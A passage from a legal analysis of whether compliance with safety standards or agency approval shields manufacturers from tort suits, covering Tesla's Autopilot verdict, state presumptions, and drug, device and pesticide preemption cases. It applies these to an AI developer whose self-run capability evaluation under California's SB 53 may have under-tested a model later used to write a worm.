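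Compliance was central to Tesla's defense. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car met or exceeded every industry standard of its time, including Society of Automotive Engineers guidance endorsed by NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. The company added that, under NHTSA's test procedures, a car wasn't supposed to warn about vehicles outside its lane. The jurors had held Tesla liable despite its evidence of compliance. The verdict doesn't show how much weight they gave that evidence, which may have helped keep Tesla's share of the blame down to a third.

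Tesla also relied on custom. More than 70 car models in 2019 had driver-assistance systems, but only the Cadillac CT6 restricted where drivers could use its system, and only four models watched the driver with a camera. Tesla argued that a single outlier can't set the standard for an industry, though in *The T. J. Hooper* only one line of tugs had supplied radios, and Hand used its example against the rest. The differences between the products gave Tesla a better argument. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it needed a restriction more. And a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist, which can cause a rear-end crash.

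Under the Florida statute *768.1256 Government rules defense* (Florida Senate, 2025), courts presume that a product is not defective if the feature that allegedly caused the harm complied with relevant federal or state standards. Courts also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a relevant standard that it had to meet before it could be sold (FindLaw's text of the same section).

Tesla's motion relied on a different section, the state-of-the-art defense, under which jurors must consider the technical knowledge that existed when the company made the product. Tesla probably chose it because no binding standard covered the features in dispute. It told the court that the plaintiffs had never identified a driver-monitoring regulation that it had broken. But if there was no such regulation, Tesla couldn't benefit from having complied with one. An AI developer that follows a voluntary testing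 standard may have the same problem.

Five years after the crash, NHTSA found that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how freely it let them use Autopilot. Tesla replied that this finding couldn't show that the design was defective in 2019.

Compliance may still affect the punitive damages. Florida allows these only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to instruct the jury that compliance with industry standards rules them out, and Bloom declined. Tesla also cited *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let another Autopilot plaintiff seek punitive damages, partly because the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom had already distinguished *Banner* before trial. In *Benavides*, unlike in *Banner*, she saw evidence that Tesla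 knew of the dangers, that other manufacturers had shown how to avoid them, and that Tesla could have fixed the alleged defect.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla, has urged the appeals court to hold that punitive damages are unavailable against a manufacturer that met industry standards. But by the foundation's own summary, one of the decisions it cites held only that compliance counts against punitive damages, even if it doesn't settle the question alone. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, with support from Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

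### The Texas presumption

Section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, which dates from 2003, requires courts to presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's formula, labeling or design if it met the mandatory federal safety standards that applied when it made the product and that governed the risk in question. The plaintiff can overcome the presumption by proving that those standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's decision that the standards were adequate.

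A parallel presumption covers products that a federal agency approved before sale. A plaintiff who tries to defeat it by showing concealment must prove that the withheld information was relevant to the product's performance and causally linked to the injury. Neither presumption applies to manufacturing defects, even if the company followed every federal rule on quality control.

The presumption applies only if the standard governs the risk in question. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), a driver had died after her airbag failed to inflate, and Kia pointed out that the car met federal Standard 208, which includes crash tests. The Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption because the family claimed that a faulty electrical connection could disable the airbag, and the standard didn't govern that risk. An AI developer could lose the presumption in the same way if a federal rule tested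 only whether its model gave dangerous advice and the harm came from the model acting as an agent.

Where the presumption does apply, it is hard to overcome. In *Wright v. Ford* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Ford after one of its SUVs reversed over and killed a small child. The vehicle met the federal standard for mirrors, and the family had not convinced the jury that the standard was inadequate. Federal regulators later made rear-view cameras compulsory in new cars, starting in 2018.

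The exceptions would treat a dishonest AI developer differently from a careless one. A developer that hid a high score from a federal agency could lose the presumption. A developer that ran a short test and never obtained the high score would have withheld nothing, so the injured person would have to overcome the presumption by proving that the federal testing standard was inadequate. Compliance with California's evaluation law would not trigger the presumption, because only federal standards count.

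### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went much further for medicines, protecting drug companies more completely than any other state. Under a 1995 law, a drug was not defective, and its maker was not liable, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it and both the drug and its label matched that approval. A patient couldn't argue that the government's standards were inadequate, as a Texas plaintiff can under section 82.008.

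In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), patients argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to a federal agency. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the FDA made its decisions for its own purposes and that the legislature could adopt those decisions as its measure of reasonable care. That reasoning would give less support to a state that protected AI developers based on a private evaluator's findings, if the evaluator existed mainly to decide who received the protection.

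The immunity had exceptions for drugs sold after the FDA had ordered them off the market and for companies that bribed FDA officials. The most important exception in practice was for fraud. To use it, a patient had to prove that the company intentionally withheld required information from the FDA or misrepresented it, and that the agency would otherwise have refused or withdrawn its approval.

Federal courts then disagreed over whether patients could use this exception. The US Supreme Court had held in *Buckman* (2001) that federal law blocks state-law claims for defrauding the FDA. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Michigan, held on the same logic that a patient could rely on the fraud exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. The Second Circuit, in New York, reached the opposite result in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert*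 (2006), a case about the diabetes drug Rezulin. It reasoned that the Michigan patients were bringing ordinary injury claims, and that fraud became an issue only because the company had invoked its immunity.

The Supreme Court heard an appeal from the New York decision and split four to four in 2008, which left the decision in place but set no precedent for other courts. A Michigan patient's chances could therefore depend on which federal court heard the case, and in Michigan's own federal courts the exception was almost useless unless the FDA had already found fraud. Legislators who want a fraud exception in an AI safe harbor would have to decide whether the plaintiff may prove the fraud or must wait for a regulator to find it.

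The case for repeal was largely about fairness. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 and agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over heart attacks and strokes, but the immunity stood in the way of claims by Michigan patients who had taken the drug. In 2011 the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the immunity also barred the state attorney general's suit to recover public money spent on Vioxx. Defenders of the law argued that the FDA could judge a drug better than a jury could, and that more lawsuits would raise prices and drive away research jobs.

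The legislature voted for repeal in 2023, and the change took effect in February 2024. Drug companies can still rely on Michigan's general rebuttable presumption for manufacturers whose products complied with government standards or had an agency's approval, which gives them roughly the same protection as a Texas manufacturer.

The immunity clearly reduced lawsuits, since courts dismissed Michigan patients' claims because of it. Its effects on prices and safety are much harder to establish, and no well-known study isolates them. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, while the FDA approves one label for the whole country and companies run one set of trials. A drug maker still faced lawsuits in other states, so it had little reason to test less or charge less because of Michigan's law. The evidence on jobs is anecdotal. Pfizer announced in 2007, with the immunity in force, that it would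 close its large research center in Ann Arbor, but it might have done so under any liability law. Michigan's experience is therefore weak evidence about a nationwide shield for AI developers, which would remove the threat of lawsuits in every state.

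## Drugs, devices and pesticides: when federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Michigan shielded drug makers by changing its own law, but federal law can block the same kind of lawsuit in every state at once. Since 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court has decided a series of cases on whether a federal agency's safety approval blocks these lawsuits. A patient who takes a brand-name drug can usually sue over its warnings, but a patient who takes a generic copy of the same drug usually can't. Differences in what exactly the agency decided and what the company could have changed without permission explain much of what Bloomberg Law's *PLIVA Inc. v. Mensing* calls a "tradition of inconsistency".

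### How federal law overrides a tort claim

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law, and courts treat tort duties as state law. If a jury can award damages because a label lacked a cancer warning, the state in practice requires that warning.

Congress sometimes includes a clause in a statute that forbids states to impose certain requirements. This is called express preemption, and the court has to decide which requirements the clause covers. A clause about labels, for example, may not block a claim that the product was badly designed.

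Without such a clause, federal law can still override a claim by implication. Under impossibility preemption, the claim fails because the company couldn't have obeyed both laws, as when a federal rule fixes the exact words of a label and state law requires different ones. Under obstacle preemption, the company could have obeyed both, but the state duty would interfere with what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. *Geier*, the airbag case, was an obstacle preemption case. Preemption is an affirmative defense, so the company has to prove the conflict.

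### Drugs and the power to change a label

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein, a method called IV push. Some of the drug reached an artery, gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about arterial injection but had no specific warning about IV push, even though giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates the danger. When Levine sued Wyeth, the trial judge told the jurors they could consider the FDA's approval, but that it didn't prove the warnings were adequate. They awarded $7.4 million, which the court reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

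The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), and Wyeth lost 6–3. Wyeth argued that it could not legally have added a warning, because a company normally needs the FDA's approval to change a label. But the FDA's "changes being effected" regulation lets a company add or strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change, before the agency reviews it. The change must be based on new information, which can include a new analysis of old data. Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier patients had lost limbs after Phenergan injections, and Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967. It could have analyzed those cases and strengthened the label.

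The FDA might have rejected the change later, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have, and Wyeth had none. The trial judge had found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA gave more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and IV drip.

Wyeth also argued obstacle preemption, claiming that juries would undermine Congress's decision to leave drug labels to an expert agency. It relied on the introduction to a 2006 FDA regulation, which declared that the agency's approval set both minimum and maximum labeling requirements. The Court gave this declaration no weight because the FDA had issued it without inviting public comment and because it reversed the agency's long-held view that lawsuits complement its work. Congress had also enacted an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but had never enacted one for prescription drugs.

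Two years later, in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the makers of a generic drug won. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy each took metoclopramide, a treatment for slow digestion, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. Some studies had found the disorder in up to 29% of long-term patients. Both women had prescriptions for the brand-name version, Reglan, but their pharmacists supplied a generic.

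Under a 1984 law, a generic maker can show that its product is equivalent to the original drug instead of repeating the clinical trials, but its label must match the brand-name label. The FDA told the Court that this duty of "sameness" continues after approval. A generic maker therefore can't use the "changes being effected" rule to change its label before the brand-name company does. It also can't send doctors a letter with a new warning, because the agency treats such letters as labeling.

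The makers admitted that they could have asked the FDA for help. If the agency had agreed, it might have negotiated a better label with the brand-name company, and the generic makers could then have copied it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a majority of five, compared this chain of events to the game Mouse Trap and held that it didn't make compliance possible. The test is whether the company could have complied with state law independently, without the government's "special permission and assistance".

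Thomas conceded that the distinction from *Wyeth* "makes little sense" from the point of view of the patients, who could have sued if their pharmacists had dispensed Reglan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the makers had never asked the FDA, so they had shown only that they might have been unable to comply. She noted that generics accounted for 75% of prescriptions dispensed in the country, and that brand-name companies often stop selling a drug once generics arrive. That can leave a drug with no seller who can both strengthen its label and be sued for failing to. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, which would probably have exposed them to suits like Levine's, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

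Karen Bartlett tried to get around *Mensing* by challenging the drug itself. According to Quimbee's summary of *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*, her pharmacist gave her a generic version of the painkiller sulindac, and it caused a skin reaction that left her disfigured, physically disabled and almost blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded $21 million. In 2013 the Supreme Court overturned the award, five to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Details* post on the case, the Court reasoned that the maker could have avoided liability only by changing the drug's composition or its label, and federal law prohibited both.

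The lower court had suggested that the maker could have obeyed both laws by not selling sulindac in New Hampshire. Justice Samuel Alito rejected this because a company can almost always leave the market, and if that counted as obeying both laws, impossibility preemption would practically never apply. He wrote that a company doesn't have to "cease acting altogether" to escape a conflict between two laws (quoted in InsureReinsure, an insurance law blog).

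*Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019) again concerned a brand-name drug, and whether its maker had the "clear evidence" that Wyeth had lacked. More than 500 patients said that Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused unusual thighbone fractures and that the company should have warned them. Merck had a better argument than Wyeth because in 2008 it had asked the FDA for permission to mention fractures in two places on the label. The FDA allowed the mention in the list of adverse reactions but refused the one in the warnings section, calling the justification inadequate. Merck's draft, however, had referred to "stress fractures", which are usually minor, and by 2011 the FDA had ordered a warning about the more serious thighbone fractures.

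The Supreme Court held that a company in Merck's position must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. The FDA must have refused through an official action with legal force, such as a formal rejection. A judge decides whether the company has shown this, because the question is mostly about the legal meaning of an agency's decision. Without the disclosure requirement, a company could send the FDA a weak request and use the rejection as a defense, even though the agency might have approved the warning if it had seen all the evidence. After the case returned to the lower courts, a federal appeals court ruled against Merck in 2024 because the FDA's letter was ambiguous. The agency might have been objecting to the words "stress fractures" and not to every possible fracture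 warning.

### Medical devices and the depth of review

The 1976 statute on medical devices expressly forbids states from imposing safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Whether this blocks a lawsuit depends largely on how the device reached the market.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Its maker, Medtronic, had sold it under a procedure for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to ones already on the market before the statute. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with about 1,200 hours on the full procedure, known as premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her suit to go ahead. The FDA had compared the pacemaker with older ones without deciding that its design was safe, so a dangerous pacemaker could pass if the older ones were equally dangerous.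 The agency had also told Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the device's safety.

Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter that had gone through the full procedure burst in his artery during heart treatment. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 for the company. The FDA had weighed this particular device's benefits against its risks before approving it, and Medtronic then needed permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that affected safety. The Court treated those conditions as federal requirements, and a verdict that the catheter needed a safer design would have added to them.

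Under *Riegel*, a patient can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law makes the same conduct a tort. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. A common example is a claim that a mistake at the factory made the device depart from its approved design. Few devices get the premarket approval that *Riegel*'s protection depends on. In 2005 the FDA gave premarket approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 as equivalent to older ones.

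A company may also have obtained its clearance by lying. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients with bone screws in their spines said the manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, had deceived the FDA. The agency had twice refused to clear the product for the spine, so the company divided it into parts and sought clearance for arm and leg bones. The patients argued that they would never have received the screws if the FDA had known the truth.

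The Court held that federal law preempted this claim. The relationship between an agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter, and the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud. If juries in every state could also punish it, applicants might protect themselves by sending the agency far more documents than it wanted. *Buckman* covers claims that depend on the agency having been deceived. As the majority in *Wyeth* pointed out, *Buckman* doesn't undercut the presumption that states may regulate health and safety. A patient can still bring a traditional injury claim if nothing else preempts it. So patients who took Fosamax could defeat Merck's defense by showing that it had told the FDA too little, but they couldn't have sued Merck for that alone.

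### Roundup and the pesticide cases

The federal pesticide statute (FIFRA) has a clause much like the one for devices, except that it covers only "labeling or packaging". The Supreme Court first interpreted it in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Texas peanut farmers said Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their crops in alkaline soil, although its label recommended it for all peanut-growing areas. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without checking whether the product worked, because it had waived that part of its review.

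The Court held that the clause didn't cover claims about defective design, defective manufacture or negligent testing, since none of them requires a company to put anything on a label. The claim about inadequate warnings did concern the label, but it could survive if the state's duty was equivalent to FIFRA's own ban on "misbranded" pesticides, whose labels contain false statements or lack necessary warnings. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to compare the two duties.

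*Bates* later helped people who blamed their cancer on Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller. Monsanto, now part of Bayer, argued that the EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning, but most courts held that the state duty to warn adequately only repeated the federal one. A Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million on a failure-to-warn claim to John Durnell, who developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years.

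On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto, seven to two, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA must find that a label contains every necessary warning before it registers a pesticide. The manufacturer must then use that label, or face civil and criminal penalties, until the agency approves or orders a change. He concluded that the approved label is therefore a federal requirement, and that the clause forbids states to demand additions to it, such as a cancer warning.

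Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates* because the EPA had not reviewed whether Strongarm worked, but had repeatedly examined whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA concluded in 1991 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and it looked again after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen. A federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but the label stayed in force. Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive" because the two statutes have nearly identical clauses and both forbid companies to change an approved label on their own.

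Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She pointed to a sentence in FIFRA under which registration is never a defense to a charge of violating the statute and is only prima facie evidence of compliance, meaning evidence that the other side can rebut. She argued that if a registered label can still be illegal, approval can't settle what the label must contain. The majority answered that this sentence concerns only the EPA's own enforcement. The government had also told the Court that the EPA doesn't penalize companies for using the label it approved, but Jackson noted that in 1999 the agency approved a Roundup label that didn't mention that the product could leak, and then fined Monsanto for the omission.

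The two sides also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without EPA approval. The majority read EPA rules to require approval for any such warning. Jackson thought those rules covered only immediate dangers, such as poisoning or burns. She listed six occasions on which the EPA had let manufacturers, including a Bayer subsidiary, add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. Those examples seriously weaken the claim that Monsanto couldn't have added the warning on its own, but they weren't decisive under an express preemption clause. As Kavanaugh noted, even if Monsanto had been free to add the warning, federal law didn't require it, so a state that did would still be adding a requirement.

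*Durnell* will probably matter well beyond weedkillers. The law firm Dechert expects its reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which are governed by laws with similar clauses. The decision doesn't end every Roundup dispute, because the pesticide clause covers only labels and packaging, and a state may still ban a pesticide outright. A judge had already given preliminary approval to a $7.25 billion settlement in a Missouri class action when the decision came out, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

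### Should approval end the argument?

Businesses usually defend preemption by comparing an agency with a jury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Bartlett* that when the FDA's experts find a drug safe, their finding should prevail over the view of laypeople applying state law. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that the patients a catheter saved never appear before the jury.

A national market also works better with one set of rules. A company can't easily print fifty labels, and the Chamber warned that drugs might be available in some states but not others. Kavanaugh added that it would be unfair to punish a company for using the label the government ordered it to use.

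Lawsuits can also lead to too many warnings. If companies add one to the label after every suit, doctors and patients may overlook the important ones or avoid a helpful treatment. In 2019 the EPA told manufacturers that it would regard a cancer warning for glyphosate as false and misleading. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result in *Wyeth*, noted a related argument, that liability can raise drug prices beyond what sick people can afford. AI developers could similarly argue that if they expect to pay for every cyberattack, they may restrict their models so tightly that hospital security staff can't use them to find weaknesses in their own networks.

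One argument against preemption is that agencies have limited capacity to oversee the products they approve. *Wyeth* put the number of drugs on the market at 11,000 and cited three reports from 2006 and 2007 that found the FDA lacked the resources, scientific capacity or procedures to oversee them properly. An advisory committee had found the FDA's budget and staff inadequate in 1955, the year the agency approved Phenergan. Companies know more about their own products than the agency does, particularly after release, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to look for problems and report them. Lawsuits also compensate injured patients. Federal drug law gives patients no right to compensation, so a patient whose state claim is preempted usually gets nothing.

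Many dangers become apparent only after approval. The FDA approved Reglan tablets in 1980 but did not order its strongest warning about tardive dyskinesia until 2009. In *Durnell*, Kavanaugh answered this objection by listing the safeguards that apply after the EPA approves a pesticide. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the agency can demand more data at any time and must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition the agency and then challenge its answer in court. This answer is reasonable if the agency has the staff to use its powers, and the EPA did review glyphosate repeatedly. It would be much weaker for frontier AI. UK AISI found that the effect of extra token budgets on cyber tests changed within months, so an approval could be out of date long before any scheduled review.

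Lawsuits can also lead companies to change products when regulators see no need for it. Bayer has removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households. When it announced the plan in 2021, it said its only reason was the risk of litigation. Whether people see this as a waste caused by juries or as tort law working as intended will depend on whether they trust the EPA's assessment.

### A developer's own evaluation

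Across these cases, protection depended on how deeply the agency had reviewed the product, whether its decision bound the company, how much the company had disclosed, and whether the company was free to make the product safer. For drugs, where Congress wrote no express preemption clause, the last factor decided most of the outcomes. Wyeth lost even though Phenergan had gone through full drug approval, while generic makers won after a review that only checked for equivalence. For devices and pesticides, the courts mainly asked what the agency had examined and what it had required.

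The developer in the hospital example designed and ran its own capability evaluation, set the danger threshold and released the model without asking any government for approval. It would have almost no preemption defense on any of these grounds. The state evaluation law it obeyed can't preempt anything, and a federal law would help only if it conflicted with the family's claim or contained an express preemption clause, as some bills in Congress do.

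The 1,200 hours of review that mattered in *Riegel* were the FDA's, so a developer's own testing wouldn't be comparable even if it took longer. That testing is evidence of reasonable care, which is a separate question. If a federal testing institute also examined the model at the developer's invitation and found it no more capable than models already on the market, its review would resemble the one in *Lohr*. The finding would be useful to a jury, but it wouldn't establish that any of the models is safe.

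*A binding decision.* No official told the developer which tasks to use or how many attempts to allow, so a jury that found the testing inadequate would be contradicting only the developer. Filing the results with an agency wouldn't change this if the agency just kept them. In 1988 Wyeth sent the FDA a revised warning. The FDA didn't respond for eight years, then told Wyeth to keep its existing wording, and even that didn't count as a decision against a stronger warning. A federal official's announcement that lawsuits slow down AI development wouldn't help much either, since the Court disregarded a similar announcement by the FDA. In his *Wyeth* opinion, Breyer suggested that a specific regulation with legal force might work if it made a label a maximum as well as a minimum. The equivalent for AI might be a federal rule that set the amount of elicitation and explained why developers shouldn't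 have to do more.

*Full disclosure.* Suppose a federal agency had approved the model after reading a summary of the evaluation. If the testers had seen that the score was still rising when they stopped, and the summary omitted this, the developer would fail the test in *Albrecht*. It would have a better argument if it had never run the longer test and so had nothing more to disclose. But the Court held it against Wyeth that the company could have analyzed its amputation reports properly and had not. A developer can likewise produce new information about an old model at any time by running the same tasks with a larger budget.

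The answer could be different under an express preemption clause like the one in FIFRA. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, the approval had preemptive force while it was in effect, and if the company had reported too little, it was up to the agency to withdraw or change the approval. *Buckman* would stop the family from suing over the omission itself. Under such a statute, an under-elicited evaluation could protect a developer for as long as the agency failed to notice the problem.

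The developer's preemption argument is weakest on its freedom to make the product safer. Like Wyeth, it doesn't need permission to act. It can retrain the model, add a safeguard, restrict who uses it or withdraw it, and it can do some of these things within hours if the model runs on its own servers. Impossibility preemption requires a federal prohibition, like the one that bound the generic drug makers. It therefore doesn't protect a smaller company that builds a product on someone else's model and can't alter that model because of a contract or a lack of access. Nor does it protect a developer that has published its model's weights and can't recall the copies.

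Congress could give AI developers the kind of protection Medtronic had in *Riegel*, but Medtronic also couldn't change its catheter's design without FDA approval. Under the same rule, a developer that discovered a new jailbreak would have to leave the model vulnerable while an agency reviewed the fix. An exception for urgent safety improvements would solve that problem, but Wyeth lost its defense because the rules for drugs included a similar exception.

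## A negligence suit today against a developer whose model passed

Congress has not set up that kind of approval system for AI models, so the patient's family would sue under state tort law. Suppose the developer and the hospital are both in California, and the developer released the model in April 2026, a month after UK AISI published its evidence on token budgets. California's evaluation law was in force by then, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

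### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

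SB 53 doesn't name any tests. The developer chooses the tasks, the amount of elicitation and the danger threshold, and must then follow those choices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

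New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's text. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic |
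| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The developer |
| Who enforces the main duties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Private suits | Penalties only in an action "brought only by the Attorney General" | Does not "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" |
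| Savings clause | "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" | The same words |

Neither statute makes compliance a defense to a tort claim. The limits on private suits stop the family from collecting the statutory penalties, but the savings clauses preserve its ordinary negligence claim. (SB 53 lets employees who report risks sue over retaliation.) New York bars any private right of action "associated with violations of this article", and a developer might argue that this wording also stops plaintiffs from using a violation to prove negligence, though the savings clause weighs against that reading.

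The definition of catastrophic risk is a problem for both sides in the hospital case. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model's help in doing harm counts only if the harm involves a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a man who used the model to write a worm was arguably supervising it.

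The developer's test for whether its model could help an amateur hacker may therefore go beyond what SB 53 required. If the developer had promised that test in its framework and then skipped it, it would have violated the statute. But the family would struggle to use that violation to establish negligence per se, because the legislature was worried about larger accidents of a different kind. For the same reason, the developer can hardly claim that the legislature decided how much testing this risk needed.

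### Duty

A California judge decides whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care, often before the two sides exchange documents. At that point the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the test result matters little. The developer can still use the law that requires the test to argue that the legislature studied AI risks and chose publication and penalties as the remedy, and that a court shouldn't add compensation.

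The savings clause is a strong answer to that. The family can also quote the finding in both statutes that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A finding doesn't create a duty, but this one makes it hard to believe that either legislature wanted published frameworks to replace reasonable care.

The developer would probably add that it had no duty to control a stranger. OpenAI made a similar argument in September 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. California courts generally apply the no-duty rule to people who merely failed to step in.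 The family would say that the developer did more, because it released the tool that made the attack possible. The claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, and the family could then request documents.

### How the test records reach the family

Discovery is the stage when each side can demand the other's evidence. In California it covers any unprivileged material that is relevant to the dispute and might lead to admissible evidence. The family's lawyers could ask for transcripts of every attempt, the score at each token budget, drafts of the published report and emails about the release date. They could also question the testers under oath and subpoena outside evaluators. The transcripts might contain working attack code, so the judge would probably let only lawyers and experts see them.

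SB 53 makes this search easier. The family can see from the published summary which assessments took place. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years. The statute also exempts some reports from public records requests, including summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. A journalist therefore can't get those reports from the state, but the exemption doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copies.

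If the developer has its lawyers commission the tests to keep the records secret, privilege protects confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts, such as how often the model succeeded. A separate protection covers material that lawyers prepare for litigation. It is a poor fit for a test that the company's framework promises for every new model, since the company would have run that test whether or not it expected a lawsuit.

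Whether the records help the developer depends largely on how its staff responded to them. Suppose the model wrote a working worm in one of 50 attempts. If the testers then ran several hundred more attempts, tried fine-tuning and recorded why they still thought the risk was low, the file would support the developer even though their conclusion proved wrong. If they noted the success and did nothing more, the same result would be the family's strongest evidence. Similarly, a curve of scores against token budgets helps the developer if it had flattened by the end of the test and hurts if it was still climbing.

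*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure, drawing on nuclear security research informed by consultations with judges, lawyers and insurers. Ramakrishnan's warning that records help plaintiffs is equally plausible and compatible with this view. Records help a company that acted sensibly on what it found. A developer that keeps no records avoids creating damaging ones, but it can't prove how carefully it tested, and a jury may wonder why a company worth billions didn't document its testing.

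The developer will also run new tests after the attack. California doesn't let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so a new safeguard would be poor evidence for the family. It's less clear whether that rule covers the new test results. The family would argue that it doesn't, because the tests investigate what went wrong, and courts often treat an investigation differently from a repair.

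### The standard of care

The developer can build a respectable case that it took reasonable care, though compliance alone won't prove it. It followed a published framework, and in SB 53 the legislature described such frameworks as "an industry best practice". Its token budget was similar to other testers'. If an outside evaluator got the same result, the developer can say that its judgment didn't depend on its commercial interests.

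In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia with a related argument. The radio host Mark Walters had sued the company after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a fraud. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the judge found OpenAI had "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT". She relied on the company's work before release to reduce false output and on its repeated warnings to users. She also refused to hold OpenAI liable just for operating a system that can make mistakes, because that would be strict liability.

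The ruling shows that a judge may accept development work as evidence of care, even when the product went wrong. It is of limited help in the hospital case because it came from a trial court in another state and concerned false statements, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. The warnings also mattered to the ruling, but a warning on the developer's website could not have protected a patient who never used the model.

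To counter this, the family needs an expert to explain what competent testers would have done in April 2026. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, can already influence the answer. UK AISI's findings of March 2026 would probably be more useful because they specifically concern cyber tests. The expert could testify that, after those findings, a careful developer would at least have checked whether its model's score rose with a larger budget.

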